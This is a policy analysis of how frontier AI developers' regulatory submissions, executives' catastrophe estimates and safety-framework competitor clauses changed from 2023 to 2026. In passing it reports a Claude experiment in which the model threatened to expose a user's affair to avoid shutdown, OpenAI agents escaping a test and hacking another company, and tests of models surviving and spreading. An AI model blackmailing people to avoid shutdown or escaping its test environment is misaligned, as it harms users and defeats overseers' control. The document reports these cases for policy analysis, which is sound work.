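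Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) made more detailed demands. Anthropic wanted developers to register large training runs with their government before starting them. Before releasing an advanced system, developers would also have to have outside experts attack it to expose its faults, a practice called external red teaming. Researchers and the government would work towards a risk threshold. If a model exceeded it and the safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators. This is the closest any of the companies came in these documents to proposing a legally binding limit on risk, though Anthropic did not say where the threshold should be.

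The table below counts mentions of China and loss-of-control passages in each document. A mention of China is any occurrence of "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) or "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party), so "Chinese Communist Party (CCP)" counts twice and "DeepSeek" does not count. A loss-of-control passage is a separate place where the company refers to AI systems that deceive people, seek power, copy themselves, act dangerously on their own or otherwise depart from human intentions. Identifying these passages takes some judgement, so another reader might get a slightly different count.

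| Submission | Mentions of China | Loss-of-control passages | What the company wanted for frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2023 | 0 | 1 | registration and licences |
| Anthropic, June 2023 | 0 | 9 | registered training runs, compulsory outside testing, a halt above a risk threshold |
| Lehane for OpenAI, March 2025 | 36 | 0 | voluntary partnership and protection from state rules |
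| Anthropic, March 2025 | 6 | 1 | government testing capacity, and compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks |
| Google, March 2025 | 2 | 0 | voluntary evaluations and protection from state rules |

Part of the change comes from the questions, since NTIA asked about accountability and the White House asked about dominance. Anthropic's 2023 comment was also twice as long as its 2025 one. But NTIA also asked whether accountability measures might harm the competitiveness of US developers, and Anthropic answered without naming China. The White House invited comments on risks, and OpenAI made none about losing control of AI. The change in the last column is even harder to attribute to the questions, because a company that still wanted licences could have asked for them either time.

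In 2023 Anthropic wanted tests of whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money, and it described work with outside evaluators on whether its own model could "survive and spread". It also worried about bias, misinformation and "race dynamics" between developers or hostile states. In March 2025 it raised none of these concerns. Its only passage on control that year asked two government bodies to study security requirements that might ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models". This request came last in a list of measures that mostly dealt with theft and espionage. Anthropic now treated competition as a goal rather than a danger, and wanted America to remain "dominant over China and our other adversaries".

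The risks that survived mostly involved an enemy: biological weapons, cyberattacks, stolen models and back doors in Chinese software. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter, because it had presented its concerns about AI as matters of national security. This may well have been the best way to get any testing at all, and a government team that can test for weapons knowledge can learn to test for other things. But loss of control is not the work of a foreign adversary, and a country cannot prevent it by beating a rival. Officials who hear only about misuse and theft have very little reason to slow the laboratories down, though they have good reason to guard them.

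In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for weaker outside limits than they had previously supported. OpenAI had supported compulsory licences and now proposed a voluntary scheme with protection from state liability. Anthropic had wanted compulsory testing before release and now wanted it only if the evidence justified it. None of the companies wrote that it would accept a higher chance of catastrophe in order to stay ahead. Their requests do not prove that they were taking less care internally, since a developer can oppose a legal requirement and still run the same tests voluntarily, but weaker requirements would leave more to the developers' choice.

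### The fight over state laws

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", from which Microsoft's testimony that day, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), took its title. Senator Ted Cruz asked how much it would harm America's chances if the government adopted a heavy-handed prior approval process for AI, on what he took to be the European model. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He preferred a single, light federal framework to fifty sets of state rules, and estimated that American models were ahead by "not a huge amount of time".

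Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but in 2025, at a hearing about beating China, he warned against prior approval. This is the clearest case among the 2025 statements of a leader publicly turning against a safeguard he had once requested. However, Cruz had worded his question to invite a no, and Altman's answer does not rule out every kind of test before release.

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Many supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would help China. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times in June. He wrote that he sympathised with the concern about China and had supported chip controls for that reason. But he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" when AI was changing quickly. He wanted Congress to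 make developers publish how they test their models and manage the risks. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Amodei began that article, in a national newspaper, with an experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal a user's affair after learning that the user planned to shut it down. His company, Anthropic, evidently still believed in the danger, though its submission to the White House three months earlier had given only half a sentence to keeping AI under control. Amodei took the rivalry with China as seriously as Altman did, but it led him to ask for restrictions on China's access to chips, while Altman asked for relief from American rules.

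The White House published *America’s AI Action Plan* on 23 July, organised around innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump said at the launch that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". The plan gave the companies much of what they wanted, including faster permits for data centres and more use of AI in government. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open models as unexpected, because some officials feared that China was benefiting from them. Meta's Joel Kaplan praised the plan on television the next day, according to Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares*. The plan also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to fund AI projects there, a much weaker measure than preempting those rules.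 It offered nothing on copyright, although Trump defended AI training in his speech.

The plan also backed research on AI interpretability and control, which neither OpenAI nor Google had requested. *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, a mostly critical response from the consumer group Public Knowledge, welcomed this research and the plan's support for national security risk evaluations, which both companies had wanted. The administration presented the research mainly as a way to make AI predictable enough for military and other high-stakes uses. Still, its willingness to fund the research makes it harder to argue that the companies could not have raised the control of AI systems with this government.

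In California, meanwhile, Wiener had written SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, including by evading the control of its developer or user.

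OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, asking California to treat a company as compliant with state rules if it had signed up to federal testing or to the European Union's code of practice for AI. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on one. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 set it apart from its rivals, but the law falls short of what the company had wanted in 2023. It does not require outside testing before release or set a threshold above which a developer must halt. Companies must state the thresholds by which they judge catastrophic risk, but they can set them wherever they like.

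After Congress declined to add preemption to a defence bill, Trump tried again to override state AI laws, signing an executive order on 11 December that described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. He told the Justice Department to challenge the state laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws he considered onerous. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law, and Lehane had conceded in a footnote in March that preemption would take an act of Congress. SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026.

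## What chance of catastrophe do company leaders give, and has any named a limit?

The companies never had to say in these policy debates how likely they thought a catastrophe was, but interviewers have been asking their leaders since 2023. Amodei has been the most willing to answer. In July 2023, the month he testified to the Senate, he told Fortune (2023) that things would probably go really well but that there was "a risk, maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported his estimate as 10–25%. Three months later he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of them going "really, really well".

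His figure may have risen by a few points, but the evidence is weak. Axios noted in September 2025 that he had given 25% before. The wording also changed between interviews, and neither "go wrong" nor "really, really badly" corresponds to a specific number of deaths.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has put the chance that AI destroys the world as high as 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists his estimate as 10–30%, while Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, gives it as 10–20%. The figures show no clear trend.

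Altman talks about the worst case without giving odds. In January 2023 he called it "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both...* He declined to give a number in July 2026, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In October he called the chance of civilisation ending "non-zero" in a Vanity Fair interview, which Zhao Ying summarised for Chinese readers in *Altman深度访谈*.

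Altman's account of the danger did change. In Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), he did not share the fear of AI that makes its own decisions and plots to take over, and called ChatGPT "a tool that is very much in human control". He may have meant only the models of the day, since OpenAI had warned about misaligned AGI a month earlier. By September 2026 he accepted that AI could escape human control, Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. That summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call.

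Google's leaders have been vaguer. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", but that humanity is more likely to rally and prevent the worst as the risk rises. Hassabis has said only that the risk is above zero. Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called the odds of extinction "not zero", according to Royle (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out...* Meta's leaders rarely discuss extreme risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

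A senior researcher and a board member have given blunter figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction within ten years was over 10%, and that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board the same month. In a public lecture in November, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering from the collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*).

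| Date | Speaker | Event | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei | "this will go wrong" | 10% or 20% | Fortune |
| June 2025 | Musk | AI destroys the world | up to 20% | Axios |
| June 2025 | Pichai | "p(doom) scenarios" | no number; "actually pretty high" | Axios |
| September 2025 | Amodei | things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Axios |
| July 2026 | Altman | AI wipes out humanity | declined to say | TMZ |
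| August 2026 | Ibrahim | AI wipes out humanity | "not zero" | Royle |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | human extinction within ten years | over 10% | Axios |
| October 2026 | Altman | the end of civilisation | "non-zero" | Zhao Ying |
| November 2026 | Christiano | death, enslavement or serious disruption within a year | about 20% | Wilkins |

Secondhand lists of these numbers need checking. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes Altman among the leaders who have given figures of about 10–25%, although he refuses to give one. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) attributes a 10% estimate to Pichai, but that was Fridman's own estimate in his conversation with Pichai.

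### What a rising estimate can show

The numbers in the table measure different things. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. In 2023 Christiano put the chance that most humans die at 20%, but the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future at 46%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website If Anyone Builds It. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer, has said 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

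Some of the estimates also depend on what people do next. Christiano thought an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as possible, so his forecast includes a guess about how careful companies and governments will be.

Even a clear rise in one person's estimate would not show that they had become more willing to take risks. Suppose Amodei had privately decided in 2023 to stop at 30%. He could then have raised his estimate from 15% to 25% and kept building without changing his limit. Showing that a limit had moved would require a leader who had promised to stop at, say, 15% and then carried on at 25%, and no leader has made such a promise.

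### Has anyone named a limit?

Altman has come closest to naming a limit. In September 2026 he called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). This implies a limit below 10%, but it could be 9% or one in a billion. He also said he did not know how anyone could estimate such a risk. If no one can, OpenAI cannot tell whether it has reached the limit.

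Altman gave a more usable condition in the same interview, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless the company can make a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions. He also said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, and that he would defy his investors if he needed to pause or stop development altogether.

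OpenAI has sometimes acted on this. It paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and Altman told Vanity Fair that it had held back a model called Astra 6.1 because it failed the company's safety standard. These decisions delayed OpenAI in a competitive market, so the condition has some effect. But OpenAI decides for itself whether its safety case is credible, and outsiders cannot tell from the word "credible" how much risk would remain.

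In October, Altman said the world should accept some "bad things" from AI, but not "catastrophic risks", according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The harms he would accept included scams, hacks and, in exchange for the freedom that open models bring, fairly serious cybersecurity incidents.

Although this sounds like a limit of zero on catastrophe, he must be willing to accept some small chance of it. He called the chance of civilisation ending "non-zero" in the same month, and a company with a limit of zero would have to stop at any estimate above zero. He has not said how small a chance he would accept. According to Zhao Ying, his explanation is that a political process should decide how much risk is acceptable, because companies should not decide it alone. He compared AI to aviation, where planes still crash despite very strict regulation.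 This is a fair argument for a public limit, but aviation regulators have set one and nobody has done so for AI, so the companies are still deciding alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei stated his own condition for stopping. He gave his belief that AI can be built safely as one of his reasons for continuing, and added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a firmer promise than Altman's because it makes no exception for a rival that keeps going. Anthropic would have to stop even if it expected China to build the technology instead.

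Amodei did not say what evidence would trigger this limit, or who would judge that evidence. The burden of proof has also shifted since 2023. Anthropic said then that it should act as though safety might be impossible unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In Amodei's 2026 version, Anthropic continues unless it comes to believe that safety is impossible. The practical difference may be small, since Anthropic was building models under the earlier wording too.

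Amodei also objected to the idea behind p(doom), that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought the risks depend on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. Nobody can reduce them to zero, he wrote, but with the right choices "we can make them very small". This is consistent with his 25% estimate from the year before, because he could believe that good choices would make the risk tiny and still doubt that everyone will make them.

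His objection is a good reason not to treat any estimate as fixed, but a company that can change the risk can still name a limit by saying how far it must reduce the risk before going ahead. "Very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which would require very different amounts of safety work.

Musk has gone ahead without stating any such condition. After xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good, that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and that he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hassabis has a condition, but it is about whether other companies would pause too, and he has not tied it to any level of danger.

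### Why they go ahead

Leaders usually justify continuing despite the danger by pointing to the benefits. Altman told ABC News in March 2023 that the ways people could use ChatGPT as a tool outweighed the risks. He made the same argument in October 2026, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's call for slower development. Amodei also said the benefits outweigh the risks when he gave his 25% estimate, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*.

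The benefits of AI can justify speed even without a rival. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower capability gains, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father had died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If AI can cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as he believes, every year of delay means more deaths that could have been prevented. But this argument is much weaker against a delay of a year or two that substantially lowers the chance of everyone dying, which is why he could make it while calling for a slowdown.

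The other common reason is that someone else would build the technology anyway. On Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, Altman said that if OpenAI did not move quickly, somebody else would (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*). He meant rival companies, and in 2023 he had also worried about other developers "who don't put some of the safety limits that we put on". Hassabis apparently feels the same pressure. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, testified in December 2025 that Hassabis had described being in a race "that they couldn't pull out of".

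China is much less prominent in these answers than in the companies' advice to the White House. Altman and Amodei gave reasons for continuing on six of these occasions between 2023 and 2026, three each, and only Amodei's two essays of autumn 2026 mentioned a foreign rival. In September he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November the first of his three reasons against stopping was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He did not name China in either sentence, but in January Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had quoted his view that China was the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI.

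Six occasions are too few to show a trend, and the setting affects the answer. A leader asked about extinction by a journalist will naturally talk about safety and benefits, and a witness at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" will talk about winning. Still, if China were the main reason these men tolerate the danger, they would probably mention it more often when asked about the danger directly. Amodei did mention it, but Altman gave reasons that would apply even if China had no AI industry.

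### Limits that outsiders propose

Russell thinks the acceptable chance of extinction from AI must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. He starts from nuclear power, where he takes the acceptable chance of a meltdown to be one in ten million a year, and sets a lower limit for extinction because it would be far worse. He concludes that current AI is 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow, which implies a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% in a decade would put the risk at least a million times above one in 100 million a year, the higher end of Russell's range.

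In December 2025 testimony excerpted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell compared his limit to the background risk from asteroids and said it was about what "the human race would accept as reasonable". His limit is 100 times lower than the highest risk of death that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. In February 2026 he told AFP that it was a dereliction of duty for governments to let companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers carries about a 17% chance of death, which is within the ranges that Musk and Amodei have given for catastrophe.

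There are two serious objections to Russell's number. The first is that nobody can measure the risk from a new technology precisely enough to show that it is below one in 100 million a year, so in practice the limit would forbid advanced AI until the science was much better, though Russell might well accept that. The second is that the number leaves out what people would gain. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead examines how high a chance of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth. On that approach, the limit rises with the expected benefits, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will accept more danger than someone who expects better chatbots.

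The level of risk the public would accept is less clear, because surveys tend to ask what people expect rather than what they would accept. In a 2023 poll of American adults, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction was around 1%, but about half gave a figure above 15%. Axios wrote in September 2026 that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. This was a journalist's judgement, not a survey result, but a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", had drawn over 110 million views that week.

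## Do the companies' written safety rules allow more risk when rivals move ahead?

Dated versions of the companies' safety frameworks show when their promises changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include clauses about competitors. Anthropic has had one since its first framework in 2023 and has broadened it twice, while the other two added theirs in early 2025. None of the clauses names China. Most apply when a rival is careless, whether or not it is ahead, but since February 2026 one of Anthropic's main promises has depended on whether Anthropic has a lead.

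### Anthropic's exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

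Anthropic allowed itself one exception, for an extreme emergency. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. If AI would help stop that actor, Anthropic might substantially loosen its own restrictions. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

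This exception was very narrow. It would not have applied if a Chinese company had only caught up with Anthropic, or had overtaken it while taking reasonable care. The exception is also the only clause in any of these frameworks that mentions a state.

In the version of its RSP that took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency exception with a footnote about competitors. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the opening, which describes a case where "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's. If that created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, because its models would add little risk. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk, including its own models' share, and press the US government to regulate.

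The footnote was attached to the rules for changing the policy. Under those rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes and the board approves them. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

The 2024 footnote was much broader than the 2023 exception. The rival no longer had to be a state or a bad actor, so OpenAI or Meta could have triggered it. Under the 2023 exception, Anthropic would have loosened its safeguards to help stop a reckless actor. The 2024 footnote required only that loosening them would do little additional harm, which is an argument from marginal risk. The change came before Trump won the 2024 election and three months before DeepSeek released R1, so neither event can explain it.

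Anthropic's main promise stayed the same throughout this period. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the 2026 rewrite, both describe a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic never gave a number for those levels.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

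Anthropic released a comprehensive rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 24 February 2026, the first version with an appendix of commitments about competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and the following account uses the July version, 3.4.

Anthropic's rewritten safety rules separate what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

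The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is clearest for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by leading states nor malicious insiders, including the developer's own chief executive, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports with outside review. It could do all of this and still be unable to show that the model was secure.

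These recommendations call for stricter safeguards because hostile states might steal the models. Anthropic wants security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, and says that developers who are all bound by one need not defend their models against each other. Rivalry with a state can therefore increase the protection a developer needs, even though it also gives the developer a reason to hurry.

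The appendix sets out when Anthropic promises to delay. In it, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
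- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover the case that people worry about most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors were safe, so it would have no duty to delay. A secretive competitor has much the same effect, because each promise applies only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in. A Chinese developer that disclosed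 little about its models or safeguards could therefore release Anthropic from both promises, even if the developer was careful and not ahead.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, after questions from readers, that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Version 3.4 says that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but this statement of intent does not commit it to pause.

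In exchange for this freedom, Anthropic agreed to disclose more. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and must acknowledge there when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. If it thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how that comparison affected the decision. In that case it must also describe what it gains by continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. When marginal risk is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too.

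Anthropic attributed the rewrite to what it called a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what several developers do. It argued that if it paused to improve safety while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up its old promise because of what it expected competitors to do, and admitted that this situation had "not yet arisen".

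Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, no single company could implement some of the strongest safeguards alone, and federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, with little progress on safety. The last reason is the closest Anthropic came to linking the rewrite to the idea of a race. It blamed the political climate for the lack of rules that would bind everyone, but did not argue that China's progress made more danger acceptable.

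Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2024 footnote supports him, but Anthropic's new policy makes the change sound larger by describing the old promise as applying "without regard to" what other developers did.

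Karnofsky is right that the old promise was never unconditional. But until 2026 the default was to stop, and Anthropic would have had to change its policy publicly before going ahead with weaker safeguards. Under the new version, it can go ahead without changing the policy, as long as it explains why. The policy did become looser, and Anthropic was unusually open about that.

### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

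The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four levels of risk: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the risk medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI kept only the high and critical levels, a change that the review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticises. The Decoder explains that a system with high capability now needs safeguards before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development.

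OpenAI introduced its competitor clause in the same update. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

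The clause applies to any frontier developer, American or Chinese. OpenAI did not mention China in it, although it came less than three months after R1 and only a month after Lehane had told the White House that America's lead was narrowing. The trigger also differs from the argument in Lehane's submission. A dangerous and poorly protected American model would activate the clause, but a Chinese model that was better than OpenAI's and equally well protected would not.

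OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes recommendations, and management makes the final decision. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when the framework appeared. Still, the duty to acknowledge any adjustment is useful because it should let outsiders tell when OpenAI has used the clause. The 2024 version of Anthropic's clause did not require the company to stay more protective than the careless rival.

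OpenAI later published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered by the EU's AI Act. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but does not replace it. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. The two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

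Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second version on 4 February 2025, the day Google deleted its list of forbidden AI applications. In the second version, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do much less good for society unless other developers adopt them too. It described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

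Google DeepMind's clause is the easiest to activate. Other organisations' failure to adopt similar protocols could be enough, even if nobody has released a dangerous system. The clause also lacks the conditions in OpenAI's, such as a public acknowledgement or a duty to stay safer than the rival. But its wording is so tentative that it is hard to say what Google DeepMind has reserved the right to do.

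Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, sets a threshold for critical risk that can depend on what competitors have released. Meta treats a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified. It promised to stop developing such a model if it could not reduce the risk. A model that offers only what people can already get elsewhere does not meet this definition, so once a competitor has released a comparable model, Meta could conclude that its own falls below the threshold. Meta would not need to relax any rule, so it might have no exception to announce.

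xAI took a different approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, which contains actual numbers. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on topics such as biological weapons, and should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. These limits do not move when a rival releases something worse, which is a point in xAI's favour. But they are limits on test scores and not on the chance of catastrophe, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass the second one.

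The table summarises the clauses. The last row of Anthropic's describes the case that its 2026 promises leave out.

| Framework | What a rival must do | Effect | Who decides | What the company must disclose | Which rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | scale so recklessly that catastrophe is imminent | restrictions may loosen, if AI helps the defence | Anthropic, consulting governments | its reasons, as far as possible | a rogue state or other bad actor |
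| Anthropic, October 2024 | pass a capability threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | required safeguards may fall | board, on a proposal from management | the overall level of risk | any developer |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | be close behind or ahead, without proven safeguards | no duty to delay | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if marginal risk is a major reason | comparison with rivals, benefits, advocacy | any competitor |
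| OpenAI, April 2025 | release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | required safeguards may fall, but must stay above the rival's | management, advised by an internal group | that it is making an adjustment | any frontier developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | fail to adopt similar protocols | adoption of its own protocols may change | the company | nothing specific | organisations across the field |
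| Meta, February 2025 | make a comparable capability available | a model may no longer count as critical | the company | nothing specific | anyone |
| xAI, August 2025 | no trigger in its numerical limits | none | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |

### What a marginal test lets through

An example with invented numbers shows how much difference these clauses could make. Suppose a careless company has released a model that creates a 5% chance of catastrophe. A second developer has a similar model, which would also create a 5% chance if the first did not exist. But many of the people who might misuse the second model already have the first, so releasing the second would raise the total only from 5% to 6%.

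An absolute limit of 2% would forbid the release, whether the developer applied it to the risk from the model alone (5%) or to the total risk (6%), but a marginal limit of one percentage point would allow it.

Without the careless company, the second developer's model would raise the risk from zero to 5% and would fail both tests. The model and its safeguards are the same in both cases, so the release is permissible only because of the careless company.

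Suppose next that five developers reason this way, one after another, and each adds one percentage point of risk. The total doubles from 5% to 10% even though every developer has kept to its limit. Williams and colleagues warned about this "boiling frog" effect. If one developer stops, the total falls only to 9%, so each can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. The total returns to 5% only if all five stop.

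The problem is worse if the models are close substitutes. If five companies offer interchangeable models and the total risk is 5%, any one of them could withdraw without changing the total, because its users would switch to another. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, although together the five are responsible for all of the risk.

One remedy is to measure every model against the same fixed baseline. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends limits on absolute risk above a stated baseline, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would have been impossible without AI. The risk added by a rival's release would then count toward the limit instead of raising it.

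Anthropic does something similar for one of its thresholds, which is whether a model could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. It compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so rivals' later releases cannot make Anthropic's models look harmless by comparison. But this fixed baseline determines only whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic may still use marginal risk in deciding whether to go ahead.

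OpenAI's conditions limit the damage differently. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival that triggered the clause, so it cannot copy that rival's safeguards. But if the rival has almost none, this condition is easy to meet. The adjustment must also not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. This test considers only the risk that one developer's adjustment adds and sets no numerical limit, and five developers could each pass it in the way the example describes.

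### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer must describe and justify how it will decide whether the systemic risks from a model are acceptable. For each identified risk, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also use estimates of the risk itself. The developer must allow a safety margin for possible errors in its assessment, and it may go on developing or selling the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

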